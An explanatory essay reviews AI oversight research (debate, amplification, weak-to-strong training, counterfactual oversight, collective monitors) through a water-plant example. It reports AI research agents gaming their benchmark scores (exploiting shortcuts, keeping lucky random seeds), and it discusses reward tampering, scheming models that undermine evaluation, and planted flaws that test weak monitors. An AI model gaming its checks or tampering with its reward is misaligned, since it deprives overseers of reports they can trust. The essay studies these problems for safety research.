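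Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Even the honest arguments were long and fragile. Some had about thirty steps when only half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident of a single step. If thirty independent steps each have a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74 per cent.

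The earlier result about PSPACE avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the bad stretch. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. These may still include conclusions whose arguments are too long for a person to check unaided. But they believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check this way.

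*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) was one response. In doubly-efficient debate, the system arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

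### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until they reach one small enough for a person to check.

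Leaving aside a factor that raises the stakes each round, the prover's reward is

s × (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the subclaim, and s is +1 if the prover bet that p was too low and −1 if it bet that p was too high. In the last round, v is the person's verdict: 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, v comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover earns money, so to speak, by catching the estimator in a contradiction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

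Take the town with one bad stretch of pipe that neither system can locate. The estimator starts by giving the plan no chance of being safe. When the prover divides the town into districts, the estimator replies that exactly one of the eight is bad and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 7/8 chance of being fine. If the prover bets that 7/8 is too low for some district, it gains 1/8 when the district is fine and loses 7/8 when it isn't. On average this comes to

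(7/8 × 1/8) − (1/8 × 7/8) = 0.

The opposite bet also gains the prover nothing, because it can't exploit an error that it can't locate. The estimator wins without finding the flawed part of the argument.

But the same tactic may cause trouble for an honest prover. Suppose the plan is safe everywhere and the estimator still says that exactly one district is bad. Its figure for the whole plan is wrong by 1, but its figure for each district is wrong by only 1/8, so the prover can win only a little on any one district.

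Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. If every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, then the chance that the overall conclusion changes must be no more than

ρ × ε.

For an argument that needs all eight districts to be fine, ρ is 8. If a conclusion needs only five of its eight supporting claims, and all eight are true, at least four would have to be wrong for it to fail, so ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels and constants ignored, the sturdier argument needs 8 debates and the fragile one needs 512, about as many as choosing stretches at random would take.

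This is awkward for a water plant, because no town would accept safe water in only five districts out of eight, and claims that nothing will go wrong anywhere tend to have exactly the form that the protocol handles worst. The prover would need an argument that can tolerate some error, perhaps one that draws on many partly independent measurements. If there is no such argument, the protocol rejects the plan, even if both systems correctly judge it to be good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot tell true arguments without that tolerance from false ones. Rejecting such plans, including some good ones, avoids much of the danger from obfuscated arguments.

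The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument. A system that had learned from experience that a plan works, but couldn't answer detailed questions about it, would not meet this condition. When both conditions hold often enough, the prover's best strategy is to give correct answers. But for the prover to be right more than 95 per cent of the time with a ρ of 2 and three levels, each condition may fail on at most one question in 1,600. With a ρ of 8, the limit is about one in 410,000. The result also applies only to the average question, so it does not rule out rare severe errors.

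The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training would find a good estimator. It shows that one exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the proof builds it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The estimator's size grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and nearly 17 million for eight. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version. The paper contains no experiments with language models and leaves open what to do when the people judging the final step make systematic mistakes.

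### Amplification

In amplification, the overseer answers hard questions with the help of M, the model she is training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this procedure Amp(M). She trains M to imitate Amp(M), which gives her a better assistant. Amp(M) then improves, and she trains M to imitate the improved version.

At first the model answers at random. The engineer can answer simple questions alone, and the model learns to copy her answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues say, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer. With four subquestions per question and five levels of splitting, the lowest level would have 1,024 copies of the engineer.

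Suppose the engineer has to judge during training whether the strange sequence would leave enough chlorine in the water at the far end of the town. The plant's minimum is 0.2 milligrams per litre (the figures here are invented). She can't answer the question directly, so she breaks it into smaller ones.

| The engineer's subquestion | Answer from a copy of the model |
|---|---|
| How much chlorine will the water contain when it leaves the plant, at the lowest point of the sequence? | 0.6 mg per litre |
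| How long does the water take to reach the far end of the town? | 10 hours |
| How much of its remaining chlorine does the water lose each hour on an ordinary night? | 8 per cent |
| Has storm water ever used up chlorine faster than that? | Yes, by as much as 16 per cent an hour |

At the ordinary rate, the water would arrive with 0.6 × 0.92^10, or 0.26 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which is enough. At the storm rate, it would arrive with 0.6 × 0.84^10, or about 0.10, half the minimum. The engineer answers that the sequence is unsafe unless the chlorine stays higher in the middle. Her choice to plan for the worst storm on record was a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such judgements along with the skill.

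The model can divide these subquestions further. For example, it could split the one about storm water into questions about what the monitors recorded after each past storm. After enough training on questions and answers of this kind, a single copy of the model can answer the whole chlorine question directly. The engineer can then use that answer to help settle a larger question, such as whether the sequence is better than an ordinary dose, which also depends on how clear the water would be and whether the staff could stop halfway.

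To save the overseer's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines the answers, and it takes her place for most of the training. They tested this method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The main model learned almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The method needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

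In these experiments, however, a fixed program took the overseer's place, and it always knew how to split the question. The tests show that the loop can be stable without an outside source of correct answers, but Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. Errors can also build up. If an answer needs four subanswers and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the answer has about a 96 per cent chance of being right, and it may itself be a subanswer to another question.

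The engineer also has to think of the right subquestions. If she hadn't asked whether storm water uses up chlorine, she would have calculated 0.26 and approved the plan, and the model would have learned to do the same. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage here, because an opponent with a reason to find fault can raise a point that hasn't occurred to any person. They suggest that amplification could match this by training a questioner to expose inconsistencies in the model's answers, which would make it similar to debate. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for both methods, since an overseer who combines hundreds of subanswers can't easily find the one that is wrong.

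*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses helpers in a similar way but trains the AI on scores from a reward model instead of on answers. The reward model predicts people's judgements. *AI Alignment* (2023) describes how, in the recursive version, agents trained on easier tasks help people rate behaviour on harder ones. At the plant, an agent trained only to forecast chlorine levels could help raters score complete dosing plans. The scheme needs each reward model to remain accurate as the agent above it improves, and each helper to be honest.

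### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a capable model on flawed labels, without trying to improve anyone's judgement. The idea is that the model may already be able to recognise a good answer, so even flawed labels can indicate which task its trainers intend. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested this by using a small model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of the future AI.

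They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

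where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 70 per cent right, the student 78 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the PGR is 8/20, or 0.4. A student that merely matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers scores 1.

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the students nearly always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 per cent when the teacher was nearly as strong, and close to nothing when it was very weak. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent. This was the most discouraging result for training future systems, because developers reward chatbots using models that make these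 predictions.

The students also copied their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, on every type of task, agreement between student and teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70 of 100 questions and a student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements are on questions the teacher got wrong, so the student has copied at least a third of the teacher's 30 errors. When the teacher was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned its mistakes. With unlimited data, a student trained in the plain way should end up imitating its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

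One remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, with the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. For chess, Burns and colleagues had more success with a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, but this made little difference on the language questions and none on the chatbot preferences.

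Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this for systems well beyond human ability. Their large models had little reason to learn how a small model goes wrong, whereas a future AI will have read a great deal about people and may find human mistakes easy to predict. If the plant's raters all disliked low chlorine on principle, for example, a student might learn what the raters would approve of instead of what keeps the water safe, and the two would agree on most of the training examples. The experiments may also have been too easy because the large models had seen plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks, and nobody has written comparable text at a superhuman level.

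Later theory supports the concern about copied errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limitations to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be reasonably accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student should not train too long on the teacher's labels. For tasks with numerical outputs, and under certain assumptions, the student can outperform its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that copies its teacher exactly does no better than the teacher.

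### AI agents work on the problem

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher and student were small open Qwen models, and the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

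Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five further days, the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000. This is a striking result on the type of task where the 2023 methods did worst. One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, addressed copied errors directly. It used several clues to estimate how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, and corrected the labels before the student trained on them.

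Not all of the gains carried over to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another failed on coding because it relied on abilities the student lacked there. When Wen and colleagues applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, and they had not tried richer ways of doing so.

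The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also reran methods with different random seeds and kept the runs that happened to score well. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts in advance. They caught the remaining ones partly because they had the correct answers and could inspect what the agents were doing.

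That points to the main limit on the evidence, which is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the true answers. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant for problems where there are no true answers to score against, so neither an agent nor a person could tell a PGR of 0.97 from one of 0.23. Wen and colleagues accept that the bottleneck now lies in designing good tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which set agents to work on ten known failures, likewise warns that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests testing agents and training methods on research projects that people have finished but that the models have never seen. This would at least provide correct answers for problems that resemble the real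 ones.

### What reaches the plant

If any of these methods succeeds, the plant receives a trained policy without the apparatus that produced it. Irving and colleagues say that a system trained by debate can stop after stating its answer, although it could also simulate a debate to strengthen that answer. For an AI that acts in the world, they propose one debate for each action during training and none afterwards. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and the model may solve the problem completely differently from the engineer. A weak-to-strong student is also deployed without its teacher.

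This makes the trained AI fast, but it also means that none of the methods has a built-in way for the AI to ask for help. The closest is a suggestion by Irving and colleagues that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the question is too hard to settle. A developer could connect that admission to an alarm in the control room, but debate includes no rule for who should answer the alarm or what the pumps should do in the meantime. Irving and colleagues also say that they did not design debate to make systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and they expect developers to need other methods for that. Without such a method, the policy will set a dose from the night's sensor readings even if the river is very different from the water it was trained on.

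## The case for combining them

Scalable oversight trains a policy that can't ask for help when it acts, and deference relies on a mentor who may not know the answer. Each approach might supply what the other lacks, and researchers have proposed several ways to combine them.

### Training that never stops

Developers usually label some data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. This goes wrong when conditions change, or when a coincidence in the training data stops holding. For instance, if every muddy river in the data was also cold, the AI may have learned to respond to temperature instead of mud. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes taking the training data from live decisions instead. The idea dates from 2016 at the latest, since *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended $50,000 grant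 for the project.

A companion essay, *Human in counterfactual loop*, describes the procedure. For each decision, the AI predicts what its overseer would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. She is actually consulted on a random sample of decisions, perhaps one in 100,000. Her answers become training data and can arrive long after the AI has acted.

At 8,640 pump adjustments a day, the draw would pick one about every twelve days. The engineer could spend a week on it, call in a water chemist or pass it to a panel. Christiano imagines an entire democracy in the engineer's role. The capability gap for that decision would be as narrow as it is in the developer's laboratory, even though the decision involved water from the actual river.

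This is hard to classify as either deference or training. The AI considers its overseer's judgement in every decision, but it nearly always predicts that judgement instead of asking her, and her few real answers serve as training labels.

The guarantee comes from the random draw. Let S be 1 if the draw selects a decision and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the draw has nothing to do with the situation or with what the AI chose,

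P(situation, action | S = 1) = P(situation, action | S = 0).

The reviewed decisions are then a fair sample of all the decisions, including those made during storms. An AI can't behave well on its training cases and badly on the rest, because nothing distinguishes the two at the moment it acts. If reviewers examine 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the AI's decisions over that period were bad. A single plant would take more than nine years to collect 300 reviews, but a company with 350 similar plants would take about ten days.

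All of this depends on the AI being unable to predict which decisions will be drawn. Suppose the review panel works office hours, so the plant draws only from daytime decisions. Training would then miss any faults that show up only at night. More subtly, a logging program might save extra sensor data shortly before a review, and the AI could learn to notice this. The plant can prevent that by making the draw after the AI has acted. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random-number generator for this, but he wants to know that a version of the scheme that needs fairly few resources would hold up in extreme cases.

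The draw's unpredictability also matters for the AI's predictions. The AI has to estimate what the overseer would say if the draw selected this decision. If it could tell that the draw would skip the decision, no evidence could ever contradict its estimate.

The guarantee concerns averages, so it gives the town little protection on any particular night. An eight-hour storm contains 2,880 adjustments, and the chance that the draw picks any of them is under 3 per cent. Even then, the verdict arrives after the water has left the plant. During the storm, the town depends on how well the AI predicts its overseer. Christiano argues that a system with a good understanding of people needs few direct examples. Anyone who hears a person ask for care with some boxes, for instance, will expect that person to object to a plan that drops them. With a strong enough predictor, he says, every failure is either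 a mistaken prediction or something that would also have happened with a real person overseeing the system. He accepts that a system with a weak understanding of people may make errors that an overseer would have caught.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the guarantee and lists problems it leaves open. A system that keeps learning can eventually adjust to a new kind of river, but one built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts. Training might also produce a model whose real goal differs from the intended one. Or an AI might foresee that a hostile party will take control of the labels, and begin serving that party before it does.

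In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the AI's score, so the AI might tamper with the machine. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, wouldn't optimise for tampering, and that the worry is part of the general problem of which goals a model acquires. Wei Dai came to think that training would have to produce an AI that tries to match the label but ignores its own power to change the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent." Random sampling doesn't help much here, because one successful act of tampering could end honest sampling.

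### An overseer who has help

Another proposal improves the mentor and leaves the agent unchanged. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee that the agent will eventually match its mentor holds for any mentor policy among the agent's mentor-models, including one that relies on help. The mentor might therefore be the engineer watching two AI systems debate, or the engineer with assistants answering her subquestions.

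If help raises the value of the engineer's dosing from 0.6 to 0.8, the lower bound on the agent's long-run performance also rises from 0.6 to 0.8, with no change to the agent's design.

Help could also widen the range of actions the agent will take. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't use the strange dosing sequence, because its mentor, the engineer, never would. If a debate would persuade her to use it on one storm night in fifty, the agent would no longer have that reason to avoid it. Kosoy's proof also requires a mentor to have some chance of choosing the best action, and help might give her that chance.

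The agent would ask more often, at least at first. In the earlier example, the agent's worst-case value was 0.5 and the engineer's estimated value was 0.7, so the agent asked 10 per cent of the time. If help raises her estimated value to 0.9, it asks 20 per cent of the time, and each answer takes as long as a debate.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorems treat the mentor as a policy the agent can learn, but an assisted mentor may keep changing. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study of human fact-checking, raters working alone improved from 75.1 per cent correct in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the last. Between those rounds, AI-gathered evidence made raters more accurate, but by the last round it made no measurable difference, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working without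 help.

Cohen and Hutter's framework can accommodate some of this, because a policy may depend on the entire history, including how long the agent has been running. But the agent's mentor-models must include the changing policy from the start. If they all describe an engineer who never improves and whose software is never updated, the true mentor isn't among them and the theorem no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues' framework is less flexible, because its mentor follows a fixed rule from a class that the agent knows in advance. It is hard to see how anyone would specify that class for an engineer and two debaters.

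The assumption of local generalization, that the mentor's answers carry over safely to similar situations, also becomes harder to rely on. An engineer who doses by habit probably satisfies it, since she treats slightly muddier water slightly differently. But suppose that one night a debater points out that the north main bypasses the storage tank, and she chooses the ordinary dose. The next night the river is almost the same, but the debater doesn't mention the bypass, and she chooses the strange sequence. If the agent copies the second answer on a night like the first, it may do great harm even though the two situations are very similar. Better help could also make her answers more consistent by drawing her attention to the same important facts each time. Which effect is larger will depend on the quality of the debaters.

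The last assumption is that the mentor, here the engineer, is safe, since Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem doesn't cover events that she causes. We trusted the engineer because her own habits were safe. Once she sees the strange sequence in a debate, with a good argument for it, she has to judge somebody else's plan rather than just choose a dose. Asking her to take over was meant to avoid that.

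The floor can rise on average while this kind of safety falls. Suppose help improves the engineer's usual results but lowers her chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent a night. Her chance of avoiding one for a thousand nights drops from 37 per cent to about 14 per cent. The plant could reduce the danger by having her choose a dose first and allowing the AI systems only to object to it. Her safe habits would still limit what goes into the water, but the agent would learn much less from her beyond what she already knew.

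### Which methods work on a live question

Only some of the training methods could help the engineer at three in the morning. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Ansh Radhakrishnan separates two ways to train a system that is more capable than the people who rate it. The first, which includes debate and amplification, tries to strengthen the rater until she is as capable as the system. Radhakrishnan reserves the term "scalable oversight" for these methods. The second, weak-to-strong generalization, leaves the rater as she is and tries to make the system learn the right lesson from her imperfect labels.

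Debate needs a question, two AI systems and a judge, and all of these are available during a live query. In amplification, the engineer can split tonight's question into parts just as she would in training. A recursive reward model trained to forecast chlorine levels can forecast them for her too. Each method leaves her better informed, and works the same way whether her answer is used to train a model or to operate the pumps.

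Weak-to-strong supervision changes the student's parameters during training, so it gives the engineer no new fact or argument when the AI asks her about the strange sequence. It may still make such questions unnecessary by producing an AI that does better than the labels it was trained on. It could also help her indirectly if developers used it to train the assistants she consults.

There is some tension between a good weak-to-strong student and the guarantees for agents with mentors. The student is valuable because it departs from its teacher where the teacher is wrong, while Plaut and colleagues' agent is safe because it stays close to its mentor. If a developer trained an agent to overrule the engineer's answers whenever it judged them mistaken, the agent might choose better doses than she does, but the proof would no longer cover it.

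A reader of Radhakrishnan's essay suggested a different way to use live questions. A strong student that has several theories about what its teacher wants could look for a new case where the theories disagree, but which is simple enough for the teacher to label well, and ask about it. Suppose the plant's AI can't tell whether the raters disliked low chlorine as such or only low chlorine at the customer's tap. It could ask the engineer about a short dip in chlorine that a storage tank would smooth out completely. She can answer that without understanding tonight's chemistry. But the AI must first realise that it has two theories, and some hard cases may have no simple equivalent.

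In training, the two families mix fairly easily, and Radhakrishnan thinks researchers should treat them as one line of work. In one of the essay's examples, a person asks a model to criticise two of its replies, then compares the replies and states how confident they are. The developer trains only on the confident comparisons. In another, a person splits a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team. The developer adds noise to the team's answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than how to simulate the team.

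The two families may differ in how well they withstand a scheming AI, one that deliberately undermines its overseers' efforts to evaluate and control it. Radhakrishnan describes a test in which one group of researchers secretly corrupts the models and another tries to get good results from them anyway. Radhakrishnan writes that it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a scheming model. A reply to the essay includes the stronger prediction that no weak-to-strong technique will pass such a test, although some methods that strengthen the overseer might.

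A method that can run on a live query isn't necessarily useful there. During training, the developer can discard a debate that went badly, and raters see a broad range of cases. A live query reaches the engineer because the AI has found something unusual. If her assistants learned from the same data as the AI, the case is likely to be unfamiliar to them too, so she gets their help on the cases where it is least reliable.

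### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues tested help under roughly these conditions. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, which is already difficult for people. The study used 1,918 sentences, with reference verdicts from high-quality raters. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers describes the set-up as a kind of sandwich, because the AI was better at checking facts than the ordinary raters but worse than experts.

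The AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, so 40 out of 50 would give a confidence of 0.8.

They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

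| Who gives the verdict | Correct on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise several people | 89.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise several people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 of the sentences. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these and people on 71.3 per cent, so handing these sentences to people produced about 30 more correct verdicts. Handing over many more would have been a mistake, because people do worse than the AI on the sentences it is confident about. All the thresholds that beat the AI alone were below 0.74.

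Raters did even better when they saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its conclusions. When Jain and colleagues added the AI's reasoning and verdict, raters tended to repeat the AI's mistakes, and it made many on these sentences. Help that is useful on cases the AI finds easy may therefore make an overseer less accurate on the cases it passes to her.

Part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may be due to practice, because the last experiment admitted raters who had taken part in earlier ones. In the study's final round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflated it slightly.

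A developer could use this division in training, to produce better labels, or at the plant, to decide which plans the engineer sees. Both uses depend on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The study's AI was fairly well calibrated, but the figures imply that it was still wrong on about 125 of the sentences for which the system accepted its verdict without asking anyone. Better help for the raters would not fix these errors, which make up roughly three-quarters of those that remained in the best version of the system.

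### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Calibrated Collective Oversight, Overman and Bayati's system of weaker overseers, works only while the AI is acting and does not change its training.

The AI proposes several actions, which always include a cautious baseline a₀, and gives each action a a score U(a) for how useful it expects the action to be. A number of overseers then score the same actions. Writing qᵢ(a) for the score from overseer i, the penalty for an action is

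Δ(a) = sum over i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

and the system takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Δ(a).

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the baseline at the plant is the ordinary dose, and the AI also proposes a slightly heavier dose and the strange sequence. The totals might be as follows, using invented scores.

| Plan | AI's score | Penalty | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 0.8 |
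|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slightly heavier dose | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Strange sequence | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, the system uses the strange sequence. At 0.4 it chooses the heavier dose, and at 0.8 the ordinary one. The overseers don't have to agree on what a good dose would be, because the penalty measures only how much their ratings of each plan differ from their ratings of the baseline. But it counts differences in both directions, so a plan that every overseer considers much better than the baseline receives the same penalty as one they all consider worse by the same amount.

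Nobody has to know the right λ in advance. After each action the system observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and applies the rule

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α),

where α is the average loss that the operator will tolerate and η is a step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a fully harmful outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes nineteen harmless outcomes to cancel one harmful outcome, which is why the system settles at no more than about one in twenty.

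The proof is short. Let λ̄ be the level above which the penalty always outweighs any gain in usefulness, so that the system takes the baseline every time (0.75 in the example). Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never does harm. Once λ passes λ̄, every loss is therefore zero and λ stops rising, so it can never exceed λ̄ + η. But λ is also a running total of past losses, since after N actions it equals

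λ(0) + η × N × (average loss − α).

Putting the two together gives

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1] / N.

If λ starts at zero in the example and the plant makes one decision a night, the bound is 16.7 per cent after 30 nights and 5.35 per cent after a thousand. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose.

For the bound to hold, the overseers only have to score every alternative at least slightly differently from the baseline. Even if they can't tell which plans are dangerous, λ rises until the system takes the baseline often enough to meet the target. A loss rate close to the target is therefore poor evidence that the overseers recognised bad actions. Good overseers matter because they let the AI do more useful work at the same level of harm.

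In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, each with a different amount of effort. About half the time, the researchers had a hidden flaw put in the most thorough solution. The other two were always honest attempts, and the one with the least effort was the baseline. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each given a proposed solution and four files chosen at random from the project.

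The last column below, added for comparison, gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most thorough solution and the baseline, in the proportion that yields the same share of flawed solutions.

| Setting | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
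| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, even when the share of compromised solutions jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, whereas a rival method based on majority votes overshot badly. But the overseers contributed little beyond this. Compared with random choice, the system solved one to four more problems out of 300, and some of that gain may come from the medium-effort solutions, which never contained a planted flaw. The experiment is good evidence that the controller works, but much weaker evidence that weak overseers can spot a strong agent's hidden flaws.

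The results from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with moral choices, are somewhat more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five Haiku overseers each watched for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5 per cent without oversight to 10.9 per cent with α at 0.10, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With α at 0.15, the violation rate was 12.7 per cent and the average reward was 55.5, about the same as without oversight. With the strictest target, 5 per cent, the violation rate was 6.2 per cent, probably because 100 moves were too few for the bound to tighten. The rewards varied a lot over the ten runs. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so harms that this model tends to overlook would not have been counted.

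The same problem would be worse at the plant, because the system can control only the losses that someone observes. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in measuring the loss average out, and that delays have a limited effect. If the laboratory reports a day late and the AI makes 8,640 decisions a day, the delay adds about 3.3 percentage points to the bound after a month, and less as time goes on. But a consistent error never averages out. If the laboratory doesn't test for some contaminant, then each time that contaminant gets through, the system records a harmless night and lowers λ.

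Overman and Bayati suggest that the baseline could be deferring to a person, in which case the overseers' penalties would determine when the AI asks the engineer. But the proof needs a baseline that never does harm. The ordinary dose may do harm on the night of a storm, and so may an engineer who has never seen such water.

Even with perfect measurements and a safe baseline, the system controls only a long-run average. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring those separately. Because no loss can exceed 1, a night when the whole town is poisoned raises λ by at most 0.285, and λ returns to its previous value after nineteen quiet nights.

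## Whether help can make a query answerable

Overman and Bayati's system can keep harm near its target level even if its overseers can't recognise a bad plan, because it falls back to the baseline. An engineer who has to approve or refuse a plan helps the town only if her answer depends on whether the plan is good. When the AI knows far more chemistry than she does, she often can't judge the plan alone. Much of the disagreement about deference is about whether debate, critiques or careful questioning could help her enough, and soon enough.

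### When a reply carries information

Two numbers describe the engineer as a judge of plans. Let d be the chance that she refuses a harmful plan, and s the chance that she approves a harmless one. If she refuses harmful and harmless plans equally often, then d equals 1 − s, and her reply says nothing about which kind of plan she saw. A query is therefore answerable only if

d + s > 1.

An engineer who refuses a fifth of all plans on a vague sense of unease has a d of 0.2 and an s of 0.8, which add up to 1. If the total were below 1, she would refuse good plans at a higher rate than bad ones, and the plant would do better to reverse her decisions.

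An answerable query may still not be worth asking. Suppose that 2 per cent of the AI's proposals are harmful, that carrying out a harmful one costs H, and that refusing a harmless one loses a benefit B. Ignoring the cost of asking, the plant does better to ask than to let the AI act alone if

0.02 × d × H > 0.98 × (1 − s) × B,

which means that H/B must exceed 49 × (1 − s)/d. There is also an upper limit. If harm is costly enough, the plant should refuse every proposal without troubling the engineer, and asking beats that policy only while H/B is below 49 × s/(1 − d).

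| d | s | Asking beats letting the AI act if H/B is above | Asking beats refusing everything if H/B is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 85.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | about 8.6 | about 278 |

With a d of 0.3 and an s of 0.7, the two limits are equal. The plant should refuse everything if the harm is more than 49 times as bad as losing the benefit, and approve everything if it is less, so the engineer's opinion never changes the best policy. Once d + s exceeds 1, her opinion does change the best policy for some ratios of harm to lost benefit, and the range of those ratios widens as her judgment improves.

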